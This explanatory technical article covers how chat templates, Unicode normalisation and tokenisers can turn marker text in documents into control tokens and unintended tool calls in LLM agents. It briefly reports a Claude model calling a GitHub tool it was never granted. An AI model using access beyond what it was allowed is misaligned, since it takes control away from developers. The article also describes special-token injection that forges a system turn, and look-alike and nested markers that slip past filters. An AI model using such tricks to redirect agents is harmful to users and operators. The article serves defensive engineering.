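# How text normalisation and tokenisation can cause unintended tool calls in LLM agents

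## How text becomes a tool call in an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with software that can act for it. The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary functions that do things like look up an order, send an email or delete a file. Hugging Face explains in *Tool use*, a guide to its Transformers library, that the model only requests a call and the developer's code has to carry it out. The request is a piece of text, so software searches the model's output for a tool call, meaning a tool name with arguments, and passes whatever it finds to the code that runs it.

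The search can produce two opposite errors. An unintended tool call occurs when software or the model misreads text that nobody meant as a request to act. A missed call occurs when a call the model attempts ends up as ordinary text. In *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, a user of the code editor Cursor described two similar prompts, one of which worked while the other put the call's raw markup into the chat window.

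In this example, a help-desk agent can read, answer and delete support tickets. A user asks it to summarise a page from the ticket system's manual. The page documents a tool named delete_ticket and prints a sample call, which nobody wants the agent to run. The sample is `{"name": "delete_ticket", "arguments": {"ticket_id": 4821}}` between two markers, which are strings that set off a role, a call or a tool result. Each marker here is the word tool_call in angle brackets, with a slash in the closing one.

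### From the user's message to the model

The message may first reach a router, a component that reads it and selects the command, tool, agent or model that will handle it. The router adds a destination, such as the help-desk agent, and leaves the message unchanged. Small systems don't use a router.

The agent's software now holds a description of every available tool and a list of messages, each with a role such as system (standing instructions), user, assistant or tool. A chat template turns these into one string or token sequence, with markers showing where each message begins and ends. Formats can differ even between models trained from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models trained from Mistral-7B, one of which marks the user's turn with a bracketed abbreviation and the other with the name of the role. The manual page, including its sample call, goes into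 the string as part of the user's message, or as a tool result if the agent fetched the page itself.

A normaliser may then rewrite the text into a standard form, for example by merging equivalent Unicode characters or by lowercasing. Hugging Face's *Components* lists this step as optional. The output is still a string and is usually identical to the input, but normalisation can turn text that nearly matches a marker into an exact match.

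Language models compute with numbers, so a tokeniser cuts the string into pieces and replaces each piece with the numeric id of an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most entries are words or word fragments, but some, called control tokens, are reserved for markers that the model learned in training to treat as structure. Tokenisers usually store control tokens as added tokens, which they match as whole strings before splitting the remaining text.

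The same characters can therefore become two different inputs. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) ran the marker that opens the assistant's turn through the tokeniser of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The default settings produced the single id 32001, while changing one setting produced six ordinary ids. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how a marker in Alibaba's Qwen3 can also become either one id or six. Both sequences decode to identical text, so a developer who inspects the request or the audit log sees the same string either way.

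The manual page can first cause harm at this step. If the tokeniser converts the markers around the sample into the ids that trigger a real call, the model receives those ids in the middle of a document.

### From the model's output to the executed tool

The model takes the sequence of ids and produces more ids, one at a time. Its training included many examples in which a call follows the opening marker, so it tends to write a call in that form when a request needs a tool. A request for a summary should produce prose, but a careful summary of a page about delete_ticket might well quote the page's sample call.

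The serving engine, which runs the model and usually also tokenises its input and parses its output, then converts the new ids back into text. This step can lose information. The standard decoding function in Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* library deletes tokens flagged as special unless the caller asks for them, so a parser that looks for those tokens would not find them. If they are kept, the text still doesn't show whether the model produced a single special token or several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters.

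The decoded text goes to an output parser, the code that searches it for tool calls. The parser returns a list of calls, each with a name and arguments, along with any remaining text for the user. Parsers have to be specific to the model because there is no common format for tool calls. Red Hat compares three formats: JSON (a standard notation for structured data) between tags, bare JSON with different field names, and a bracketed marker followed by something like a line of Python. vLLM is a popular open-source serving engine, and its documentation, *Tool Calling*, lists a parser for each family of models. In vLLM's automatic mode, where the model may or may not call a tool, its output is unconstrained and the parser extracts calls "from raw text", unless the developer has switched on strict checking for at least one tool.

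The manual page can also cause an unintended call at the parsing stage, even if the tokeniser handled the page correctly and the model understood it as documentation. If the model quotes the sample in its summary, a parser that searches for the markers can extract a complete, well-formed call to delete_ticket.

A guard, if the developer has installed one, approves or blocks the call before it runs. It may be a rule in code or a question to the user. The Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* specification, for instance, provides four answers: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. After an "always" answer the agent stops asking, so a user who had chosen "allow always" for deletions would not be asked about ticket 4821. Checking that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form would not help much either, since an example call in a good manual is valid and would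 pass.

The executor runs the approved call and adds its result to the conversation as a message with the tool role, and the loop starts again at the chat template. Execution can also alter text. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces commands through five hops between the agent and the program that receives them. At one hop, a second round of parsing strips quotation marks, so `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. The call itself was intended, unlike the one in the manual example, but the fault can be just as hard to notice because some of these changes produce no error in the result returned to the agent.

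### Commands and content in one stream

Engineers call this arrangement in-band signalling because the signals that control a system travel in the same channel as the content it carries. The developer Armin Ronacher applies the term to tool calls in his post *Better Models* (2026) and calls the signalling "rather crude".

SQL injection is the familiar precedent. A website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's name into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. If the visitor enters a quotation mark followed by an instruction to delete a table, the database cannot distinguish that instruction from the website's own command, and deletes the table. The standard fix is to send the command and the data separately.

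Chat formats could also have kept markers separate from text. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) reproduces the syntax of OpenAI's ChatML format, released in March 2023, which listed each marker as its own object, apart from the surrounding strings of text. Once software flattens that list into a single string, a marker typed by a user is identical to one added by the software.

A model can accidentally produce text that works as a command. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) describes GPT-4 writing code that involved an older model's tokeniser. The code called for the string that marks the end of a document. When GPT-4 produced that string, it treated the document as finished and began an unrelated one about obesity. Carlini found that the system ignored the same string in a user's message, but could only guess at the cause inside OpenAI's software. No tool was involved,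 and nobody had planted the string, which belonged in the program GPT-4 was writing.

The best-known early statement of the general problem came a year later, in a warning that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in August 2024. Willison's post took its title and most of its substance from this warning. Karpathy argued that tokenisers that search their input for marker strings create "footguns at best" (features that make it easy for programmers to cause harm by mistake) and at worst security holes equivalent to SQL injection. He showed that, under the Llama 3 tokeniser's default settings, an end-of-text marker typed as part of a sentence became the real control token. He proposed a remedy similar to the one used for databases, in which functions that encode text never produce control tokens and separate code inserts them. He also guessed that about half of existing code had bugs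 of this sort.

Karpathy and Willison both thought that the library function which applies a chat template probably avoided the problem, and Willison asked for confirmation. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 tokenisers from the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. All of them converted marker text in a user's message into a control token, and 99.6 per cent also did so through the template function. This happens because one encoder handles both the template, which has to be able to produce control tokens, and the messages, which should not produce them. These figures describe default behaviour, so a developer who takes no precautions is exposed. An application can add its own protection, so the figures do not contradict Karpathy's guess about code.

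The comparison with SQL has a limit. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, called LLM systems "inherently confusable", most critically when they call tools. Fixes for SQL injection enforce a boundary between data and instructions, as the trade body ADS noted in *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), and a language model has no such boundary inside it. The boundary is easier to enforce in the tokeniser. Because the tokeniser is conventional software, a developer can guarantee that message text never becomes a control token, as Yang and colleagues do. That guarantee doesn't cover how the model interprets a document full of text that looks like markers.

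### Accident, model error and attack

Several other failures also cause a tool to run when it should not. They have different causes, so a fix for one may not work for another.

A model can respond to a request by calling the wrong tool, as when a user asks the help-desk agent to close a ticket and it deletes the ticket instead. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes confusing similar tools, such as sending a text message instead of an email, from choosing a tool unrelated to the request.

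A model can also invent a tool, for example by calling remove_ticket when only delete_ticket exists. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists made-up function names among seven recurring types of tool-use error. The surrounding framework can contribute too. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a developer's complaint that AutoGen, a toolkit for building agents, tried to call nonexistent functions that had the names of other agents. Sometimes the model invents only part of a call. Ronacher found that recent Claude models added made-up fields to otherwise correct file edits. In one user's session, this happened in about a fifth of attempts.

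An invented tool name normally just produces an error, unless it happens to match a real tool. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) describes a case in which a developer gave a Claude model access to a single GitHub function, for listing issues, and the model successfully called another one that returned the developer's email address. The system had not checked the name in the call against the list of tools the model had been given. A better parser would not have prevented this, because the call was intentional and the parser had read it correctly.

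Prompt injection differs from an accidental tool call in that someone intends the result. An attacker plants text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. For example, a stranger might edit the manual page so that its sample call names a ticket they want deleted. The software may behave identically if the manual's author chose that ticket number at random, but the deletion would then be an accident.

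Accidents of this kind do seem to happen, although few public reports exist. In *Cursor Tool Call Injection Vulnerability*, a forum user reported that when asked to explain the syntax of tool calls, Cursor's assistant responded that a tool was "not found", apparently because it had tried to run the example. This is one user's account, which Cursor did not confirm in the thread. The name in the example matched no tool, which may be the only reason nothing ran; delete_ticket would have matched. Innocent text can certainly contain markers. In *Disallowed special token found*, a programmer complained that a coding assistant refused to read the files in a repository for a course on language models because they contained such strings.

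Most controlled experiments, however, use deliberately planted text. They are still informative about accidents, because a tokeniser or parser receives only characters, not the writer's intent. With the same software and settings, a marker that becomes a control token in a hostile web page also becomes one in a manual. Some experiments also isolate the effect of the control tokens themselves. Zhan and colleagues, for example, kept the text of their attacks fixed and changed only the token ids, which lowered the attacks' success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families and by 8 points on the fourth.

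The attack success rates do not carry over to harmless text. Zhan and colleagues' planted text closes the tool's turn, opens a false system turn containing an instruction, and then reopens the user's turn. A manual page would hardly ever contain that whole sequence by chance. The closest measurement for harmless text is a test by Yang and colleagues, who gave five models 200 tasks such as copying or counting the markers in a block of text. The models got 8.5 per cent right under standard tokenisation and 59.9 per cent when the markers stayed ordinary text. Conversion therefore does damage even without an attacker, but the damage in this test was wrong answers, and the models had no tools to call. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the test does not establish how often such text appears in ordinary work.

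## How Unicode normalisation can create or destroy a tool-call marker

A tokeniser recognises a marker by comparing characters, and many characters have near-duplicates in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Suppose the help-desk agent's user asks for a summary of the Japanese edition of the manual, whose author typed the sample call with a Japanese keyboard and so put wide brackets around tool_call. The tokeniser treats wide and ordinary brackets as different characters, so it recognises a marker only if another component converts the wide brackets to ordinary ones first. The same conversion can damage a genuine marker that contains wide characters and cause a missed call.

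### The four normalisation forms

A character's number in Unicode is its code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". Some characters have more than one spelling. For example, Ç can be a single code point or a C followed by a separate code point for the cedilla. A search for one spelling would miss the other unless software normalises the text first.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent spellings, like the two versions of Ç, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents, like a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9, represent the same underlying character but may look or behave differently.

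Unicode defines four standard normalisation forms. NFD splits characters into their canonical parts and puts accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then recombines the parts where it can. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC, except that they also replace characters with their compatibility equivalents when splitting them. The K stands for "compatibility", because C already stood for "composition".

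The Japanese syllable ga behaves differently under each normalisation form. Its ordinary version is one code point, and its half-width version is two: a half-width ka and a half-width voicing mark.

| Form | Ordinary ga (U+30AC) | Half-width ga (U+FF76 U+FF9E) |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | U+30AB U+3099 | U+FF76 U+FF9E |
| NFC | U+30AC | U+FF76 U+FF9E |
| NFKD | U+30AB U+3099 | U+30AB U+3099 |
| NFKC | U+30AC | U+30AC |

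After NFKC, the two versions are identical, so no one can tell from the text which one the author typed. The K forms also turn the single-character Roman numeral Ⅳ into the letters I and V, and i⁹ into i9, which could change the meaning of a formula. The Unicode Consortium compares the K forms to converting text to upper or lower case, and warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFC preserves these distinctions.

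Developers have a reason to normalise anyway, because models often read unusual characters poorly. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers, which took several approaches to Unicode normalisation. All the models struggled with text in special Unicode formatting, such as letters inside circles. The test used multiple-choice questions and did not measure tool calls.

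Even the K forms don't merge all characters that look alike. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a remain different characters in all four forms, so normalisation doesn't turn a marker containing a Cyrillic letter into a working one.

Joining two pieces of normalised text can produce text that is no longer normalised. For example, the letter a and a combining circumflex are each in NFC, but NFC replaces the pair with the single character â. All four normalisation forms have this problem, and a chat template joins text constantly because it places messages between markers. All four forms leave ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation) unchanged, so an ASCII marker is safe by itself, but the text next to it can affect it. If a marker's closing angle bracket (>) is followed by U+0338, a slash that overlays the preceding character, NFC merges the two into ≯, the "not greater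 than" sign (U+226F).

A marker could lose its last character in this way if the template put a message directly after it, the message began with that combining slash, and a later component normalised the whole string. Few messages begin like that, but one could if software cut a document in the middle of a decomposed ≠, which is an equals sign followed by the same slash. Normalising each message separately, and not the finished string, would avoid the problem.

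### From a full-width sample to a live marker

In the Japanese manual, the opening marker appears as ＜tool＿call＞. The letters are ordinary, but the brackets and underscore are "full-width" characters, which are as wide as a Japanese character. NFC and NFKC treat the full-width characters as follows.

| Character in the manual | Code point | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width opening bracket | U+FF1C | U+FF1C | U+003C |
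| t, o, o, l | U+0074 U+006F U+006F U+006C | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Full-width underscore | U+FF3F | U+FF3F | U+005F |
| c, a, l, l | U+0063 U+0061 U+006C U+006C | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Full-width closing bracket | U+FF1E | U+FF1E | U+003E |

The last column contains exactly the code points of the live marker. The closing marker changes in the same way, because NFKC also replaces the full-width slash (U+FF0F) with an ordinary one. Typing the letters in full-width too would give the same result.

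NFKC can also make the call inside the markers valid. It converts full-width braces, quotation marks, colons, commas and digits to ASCII, so even a sample typed entirely in full-width characters would become a valid JSON call to delete ticket 4821. But NFKC doesn't change curly quotation marks, and a strict JSON parser would reject them.

Components other than the tokeniser can also apply NFKC, such as a program that cleans web pages, a search index that stores normalised copies of documents, or a security filter that normalises text to catch disguised attacks. A check for markers has to come after the last normalisation step, because an earlier check would find only full-width characters.

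Normalisation can also undo a safety measure. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that replaces markers in messages with full-width look-alikes, so that the tokeniser doesn't recognise them. If an application then applied NFKC, it would turn the look-alikes back into real markers.

### A genuine marker that stops matching

DeepSeek uses full-width characters in its genuine markers. In its V3 and R1 models, the marker that opens a group of tool calls has a full-width bar (U+FF5C) just inside each of its ordinary angle brackets. NFC leaves these bars unchanged, but NFKC replaces both with the ordinary bar (U+007C), so the marker no longer matches its entry in the model's vocabulary.

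If an application normalises the finished prompt, the tokeniser splits the damaged markers into ordinary pieces, and the model loses the structure it learned to rely on. Normalising the model's output before parsing it would cause a missed call, because the parser searches for full-width bars and the output now contains ordinary ones.

A developer could fix the mismatch by normalising the stored markers as well as the text, but the same string written with ordinary bars would then also count as a marker. DeepSeek's unusual characters are useful partly because people are unlikely to type them by accident, and this fix would lose that advantage.

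A similar fault seems to have affected a model that answers questions about pictures. In the Hugging Face forum thread *what are the changes from `normalized=true` to `false` in `special_tokens_map.json`?*, a user showed that the model gave different answers depending on the tokeniser's `normalized` setting. A member of the team behind the model replied that, after a recent change to the library, special tokens with that setting switched on could break into several pieces. The model had been trained with such tokens marking where an image appears. The thread doesn't involve tools or an attacker, but a tool-call marker could break in the same way.

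### Whether matching or normalisation comes first

According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, an added token's `normalized` setting determines whether the tokeniser looks for that token before or after normalising the text. In the documentation's example, the added token is "yesterday" and the normaliser converts text to lower case. With the setting on, the tokeniser can find the token in "I saw a lion Yesterday".

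Order has the same effect on markers. The table below assumes that the tokeniser stores each marker in its original form.

| Text | What the normaliser does | If matching comes first | If normalisation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker with full-width brackets and underscore | Applies NFKC | Ordinary text | Control token |
| A DeepSeek marker with its full-width bars | Applies NFKC | Control token | Ordinary text |
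| The marker in capital letters | Converts to lower case | Ordinary text | Control token |
| The marker with an invisible character inside | Deletes the character | Ordinary text | Control token |

In Hugging Face's library, the setting is on by default for tokens added with `add_tokens` and off for those added with `add_special_tokens`. If a developer trains a model to use a new tool marker and adds it with `add_tokens`, the tokeniser will therefore look for the marker after normalisation unless the developer changes the setting. This matters only if the tokeniser has a normaliser that can produce the marker. NFC would almost never do so, while NFKC and lowercasing easily could.

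Matching markers before normalising is safer for the Japanese manual, but some risk remains. The tokeniser finds no marker in the full-width text, then normalises it and splits it into ordinary tokens that spell the live marker. If the model quotes them in its summary, the parser could extract the call, as with the original manual page. Even if the parser ignores it, the summary becomes part of the conversation, and on the next turn the tokeniser matches the marker before normalisation.

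SentencePiece, a tokeniser library from Google, normalises text by default. Its documentation page *Use custom normalization rule* describes the default as a variant of NFKC with extra rules for spaces. Developers can choose standard NFKC, add case folding (mostly converting to lower case) to either version, or turn character normalisation off with a rule named "identity". The library stores the chosen rule in the model file, so anyone who downloads the model gets the same normalisation automatically. The documentation also notes that the library doesn't implement all of NFKC, so testing a string with another NFKC function may give a different result.

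According to the newer documentation, SentencePiece always normalises text before tokenising it, but the normaliser may not damage every marker. For example, sentencepiece-rs, a Rust rewrite of the library, first looks for symbols that the developer has defined and leaves them unchanged. This would protect a genuine marker with full-width bars if the developer had defined it as such a symbol, but the normaliser would still convert the full-width sample in the Japanese manual, which isn't a defined symbol.

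The serving engine can change the order too. By default, vLLM uses Hugging Face's standard library, which applies the normaliser in the model's tokeniser file and follows the `normalized` setting. vLLM also offers a faster replacement, fastokens, for models including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. If a developer enables fastokens with its environment variable, vLLM uses it in every Hugging Face "fast" tokeniser that the process loads afterwards.

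According to its source code, fastokens (version 0.2.0) searches the raw text for all added tokens and normalises only what remains. It reads each token's text, id and special flag, but doesn't use the `normalized` setting when matching. It should agree with Hugging Face's library when that setting is off, as it is in all of fastokens' own tests of marker matching. If the setting is on and the normaliser applies NFKC, Hugging Face's library would find a control token in the Japanese manual and fastokens wouldn't. A developer who switched to fastokens for speed could therefore change which text counts as a marker without changing the model.

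Some models can't use fastokens. NVIDIA's *fastokens tokenizer* says that fastokens lacks some normalisers, and that NVIDIA's serving software, Dynamo, logs a warning and falls back to Hugging Face's library when a tokeniser needs an unsupported component. Requesting fastokens then leaves the original order in place.

llama.cpp, another popular serving engine, has its own tokeniser code and doesn't call Hugging Face's library. The `normalized` setting in a model's original files is therefore weak evidence of how llama.cpp will treat the text. A developer can check directly by running the full-width sample through the engine's tokeniser and looking for the marker's id in the result.

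### Capital letters, spaces and invisible characters

A tokeniser can apply several kinds of rewriting in sequence. One example from Hugging Face applies NFKC and then converts the result to lower case. This would turn a heading that prints the marker in capitals into a live marker, whether the brackets were full-width or ordinary. It would also destroy the marker that Mistral's models use for tool calls, because that marker is in capitals.

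The order of steps in such a sequence also matters. Lecture slides from Aoyama Gakuin University describe a real flaw that let an attacker take over another user's account on a website. The attacker registered the username ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, in raised capitals, and requested a password reset. The site converted this name to BIGBIRD, and converting it again produced bigbird, the victim's username. Applying NFKC twice gives the same result as applying it once, but this may not be true of NFKC combined with lowercasing. Raised capitals have no lowercase version, so if lowercasing comes first, it leaves them unchanged and NFKC then turns them into ordinary capitals. A marker could get past a check in the same way if a later component repeated the conversion.

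Many normalisers also remove extra whitespace. By default, SentencePiece reduces a run of spaces to one and removes spaces at the beginning and end. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* shows a rule that replaces any run of whitespace, which can include line breaks, with one space. Both rules leave one space in a gap inside a marker, so they can't join its two halves, but a rule that deletes all spaces can. The first two rules can still affect a parser that expects a marker to be on its own line or to contain a space.

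Testing these rules separately can be misleading. In Python, SentencePiece's standalone normaliser doesn't remove extra spaces unless the developer asks it to, even if the model file has that setting on. A test with that tool could therefore show extra spaces that disappear when the model runs.

Deleting invisible characters is a more realistic way to join fragments. People who write documentation sometimes put a zero-width space (U+200B) inside a piece of code to stop software from acting on it. Suppose the manual's author puts one after the underscore in tool_call. The page looks normal, but the marker doesn't match. None of the four Unicode normalisation forms removes the zero-width space, so normalisation alone doesn't restore the marker. However, a cleaning step that deletes invisible characters would restore it. The SentencePiece tokeniser can also do this, because it allows custom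 rules that replace a character with nothing.

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that deleting tag characters from a string can create a new one. Tag characters are invisible Unicode characters that attackers can use to hide instructions in an email. Java stores each one as two halves. AWS placed a complete tag character between two unmatched halves and ran the string through a filter that deletes tag characters. The filter removed the complete character, which left the outer halves side by side, and they formed a new tag character.

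AWS's solution repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, and also deletes unmatched halves. Its Python version needs only one pass because Python doesn't combine the halves in this way. Both versions damage some legitimate text. For example, the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales depend on tag characters and may appear to the model as plain black flags.

The same mistake can happen with visible text. If someone writes a complete marker inside another, a filter that deletes markers in a single pass removes the inner one and joins the halves of the outer one into a new marker. This pattern is unlikely to occur by accident, unlike a zero-width space in a manual. Replacing the deleted text with a visible placeholder would keep the halves apart in both cases, but it would also change the document.

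### How often altered markers get through

Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered versions of control-token markers and checked whether the tokeniser still produced a control token. The alterations included changed case, extra spaces, zero-width characters, full-width characters and all four Unicode normalisation forms. By default, 27.3 per cent produced a control token. The fix developers usually recommend is a setting that makes the tokeniser split special tokens like ordinary text. With this setting, the figure was 5.1 per cent overall but still 18.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, because that model doesn't flag six of its eight control tokens as special.

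These figures are probably weak evidence of how often normalisation creates markers. Filters that listed the exact marker strings blocked every altered version in the test. Such a filter would miss a full-width marker that became a working marker only later, inside the tokeniser. The versions that got through therefore probably still contained an intact marker, perhaps with spaces around it. Some may not have been altered, because the four Unicode normalisation forms leave an ASCII marker unchanged. Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for each kind of alteration.

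The altered markers were also artificial, so 27.3 per cent isn't the chance that an unusual character in a real document will trigger a control token. An application's risk depends mainly on whether any component applies NFKC, lowercasing or deletion before the tokeniser or parser looks for markers.

### An invisible character inside an identifier

An unusual character can also disrupt a tool call without changing the markers. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked models to call a tool and copy an identifier exactly into one of its arguments. One identifier was "ID-892" with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) after the hyphen. This invisible character normally controls whether neighbouring letters connect, and Persian spelling requires it in many words.

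OpenAI's GPT-4o usually copied the identifier and produced valid JSON. Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters frequently added a line break after the invisible character. JSON doesn't allow a raw line break inside a string, so the parser rejected the call. Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to the way Llama's tokeniser splits the identifier into unusual pieces. Across their test strings, the more two tokenisers differed in how they split a string, the more the models tended to differ in how often their calls failed (a correlation of 0.54).

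The researchers wanted to identify which model runs behind an agent, not to measure ordinary reliability, so they searched for strings that GPT-4o would handle well and other models would often get wrong. The results show that a single invisible character can break a call, but not how often this happens with real identifiers.

At first, the call merely failed, but the attempts to repair it carried a further risk. After the error, the smaller Llama model often shortened the identifier, and the tool's validation rejected the shortened version. The larger model more often escaped the line break, as JSON requires, which brought it closer to a successful call. But an identifier with an extra line break isn't the one the user asked for, even if the JSON is valid. In the help-desk example, a tool that accepted shortened ticket numbers could act on the wrong ticket.

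Zhao and colleagues note that software that removes invisible characters could suppress some of these failures. Removing them from the whole document could also join the two halves of a marker, so it would be safer to remove them only from fields, such as ticket numbers, where they have no legitimate use.

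## How a tokeniser turns marker text into control tokens

The sample call in the English edition of the help-desk manual contains the exact markers, so it can cause an unintended tool call even without unusual characters. The tokeniser normally turns these markers into control tokens, and the setting developers usually rely on to prevent this often doesn't cover tool-call markers.

### From characters to token ids

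The fastokens source code shows the usual order. The tokeniser first scans the text from left to right for any string on its list of added tokens. If two entries match from the same character, it takes the longer one, so it chooses a marker over a lone opening bracket. It outputs each matched entry's id directly.

The text between matches then goes through the normaliser and a pre-tokeniser, which cuts it into rough words. Finally, a subword algorithm splits each rough word into vocabulary entries. The most common algorithm, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, following a list of joins learned from a large body of text. A common word usually ends up as one token and a rare string as several.

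The tokeniser matches added tokens before the pre-tokeniser runs, so they skip all the later rules. Suppose a developer adds every three-digit number as an added token, and the pre-tokeniser groups digits from the right, as people do when they write thousands. The number 1234567890 should become 1, 234, 567 and 890, but the tokeniser matches the added tokens from the left and produces 123, 456, 789 and 0.

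The matching step also ignores context. It matches a marker in a quotation, a code sample or the middle of a sentence, even with a backslash in front of it. Wrapping the manual page in JSON may not help, because JSON allows angle brackets inside strings, although some libraries escape them. Hugging Face offers an option that stops an added token from matching inside a longer word, but it is off by default and is meant for tokens like "ing". It would not stop the markers in the manual from matching, because they stand alone.

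In Qwen3, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long and consists of im_start with a vertical bar and an angle bracket on each side. If the matching step recognises the marker, the tokeniser turns it into a control token. Otherwise, the tokeniser treats it as ordinary text.

| | Matching step recognises the marker | Matching step skips the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | One | Six |
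| Tokens | The control token for opening a turn | Opening bracket, vertical bar, "im", "_start", vertical bar, closing bracket |
| Decoded text | The twelve characters | The same twelve characters |

The model looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each id. Zhan and colleagues explain that the control token's vector appeared in the model's input at every real turn boundary during the later stages of training. The other six vectors appeared when the model was trained on ordinary text.

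BPE usually can't produce a control token by itself, because its merges produce only tokens in the base vocabulary and control tokens normally have ids above that range. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 is an exception. It has five tool markers in its base vocabulary, so removing them from the matching list might not stop BPE from producing them.

Calling the BPE code directly avoids the matching step, but Zhan and colleagues found that it also bypasses the normaliser and pre-tokeniser. As a result, the text loses leading spaces and some accents, and an emoji produces no tokens. A developer who tested only with markers would miss these errors, because markers in plain ASCII come out correctly.

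### When message text is safe

Yang and colleagues express the requirement for safe tokenisation as a condition:

E(t) ∩ C = ∅

Here t is any text from a message or document, E is the encoder (the function that turns text into ids), and E(t) is the set of ids it produces for t. C is the set of ids for the control tokens that the chat template uses. The symbol ∩ selects the ids that appear in both sets, and ∅ is the empty set. The formula means that message text must never produce a control token.

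The manual page violates this condition. *How to understand the special tokens*, a Hugging Face forum thread, includes part of a Qwen tokeniser's vocabulary, in which the opening and closing tool-call markers have the ids 151657 and 151658. If t is the manual page, E(t) contains both ids. C also contains them, because the template uses the same markers for real calls, so the sets overlap.

A single encoder that handles both the template and the messages cannot satisfy the condition, because it would have to return a control token when a marker came from the template and ordinary tokens when a user typed the same string.

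The chat template discards the information about who wrote each string when it joins everything together, so better pattern matching can't distinguish the template's own markers from identical text in a message. A developer can keep that information by encoding messages separately with a function that can't produce control tokens.

The condition applies to every possible t, so it is hard to establish by testing. A test can find a string that breaks it, but many harmless results don't prove that the next string is safe. The condition also applies to the text that the tokeniser finally receives. If a search tool returns the manual page in two chunks and the cut falls inside a marker, neither chunk contains the complete marker, but joining the chunks before tokenising restores it.

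The condition covers only the control tokens that the chat template uses, although a vocabulary can contain other tokens with effects of their own.

### What the "special" flag means

Hugging Face's library gives each added token a true-or-false flag named `special`. According to the library's code comments, in a copy which GeneNetwork (a genetics research service) hosts, the flag determines whether the tokeniser skips the token when decoding, although its name suggests that it identifies control tokens. Skipping these tokens keeps end-of-turn markers, for example, out of the text that users see.

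Whether a token is a control token depends on what the model learned in training. A marker can therefore strongly affect the model without being classed as special, as several in the Qwen list from the forum do.

| Added tokens | Ids | `special` |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders for images, video and other visual input | 151654–151656 | True |
| Tool-call markers | 151657–151658 | False |
| Markers for code completion and repositories | 151659–151664 | False |
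| Tool-result markers | 151665–151666 | False |
| Reasoning markers | 151667–151668 | False |

A plausible reason for setting the flag to false is that it keeps the tool-call markers in the decoded text, where the output parser looks for them. However, it also makes the markers harder to control in the input.

The developer who posted the list was understandably confused, because the contents of the library's `all_special_tokens` attribute matched neither the full list of added tokens nor the ones with the flag set to true. Anyone checking which markers a model has should read the full list of added tokens.

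### Why `split_special_tokens` misses tool markers

The usual advice for protecting message text is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, which Hugging Face added to its Transformers library in August 2023. This option makes the matching step skip special tokens, so their text goes to the subword algorithm instead. The step still matches added tokens that are not marked as special.

The effect on a Qwen3 model would be as follows.

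| Text in the message | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| The marker that opens a turn (special) | One control token | Six ordinary tokens |
| The marker that opens a tool call (non-special) | One control token | One control token |

The help-desk agent would therefore still receive control tokens around the sample call to delete_ticket. Zhan and colleagues point out that the library raises no error. A developer who tested the setting with a turn marker would see it work.

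The setting is useful only for messages encoded separately from the template. If a developer applies it to the finished prompt, the tokeniser also splits the template's genuine special markers, and the model loses the boundaries between turns. Hugging Face's documentation warns that the setting changes the tokeniser's internal state, so using separate tokenisers for messages and the template would be safer than turning the setting on and off in a shared one.

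### How tiktoken handles the same text

By default, OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, will not encode text that contains a special token. According to comments in a copy of the code hosted by GeneNetwork, such tokens "can be used to trick a model" into unwanted behaviour.

The tokeniser converts markers listed in the `allowed_special` argument, which is empty by default, into control tokens. It raises an error if the input contains a marker listed in `disallowed_special`, which by default includes every marker not in `allowed_special`. It treats a marker on neither list as ordinary text. The documentation gives examples using GPT-2's end-of-document marker.

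| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Defaults | An error |
| `allowed_special="all"` | One id, 50256 |
| `disallowed_special=()` | Seven ordinary ids |

The tiktoken code keeps all special tokens in one table, has no separate flag for them, and checks the whole table by default. This suggests that a tool marker would escape the check only if the developer had stored it in the ordinary vocabulary or left it out of a custom list. Zhan and colleagues describe a wider gap, writing that the check, like Hugging Face's setting, leaves non-special added tokens intact.

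Raising an error on marker text prevents an unintended tool call, but it also stops the help-desk agent from reading the manual. The coding assistant in *Disallowed special token found* similarly rejected its user's files. A reply in that thread described the rejection as a deliberate protection against prompt injection. Another post suggested replacing the markers with safe equivalents, as web pages do with HTML.

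The first fix listed in tiktoken's error message is to add the marker to `allowed_special`, which is meant for developers who want a special token. A developer who does this only to clear the error allows marker text to become a control token, which the check exists to prevent. For ordinary documents, the right choice is to empty `disallowed_special` or call `encode_ordinary`, which ignores special tokens.

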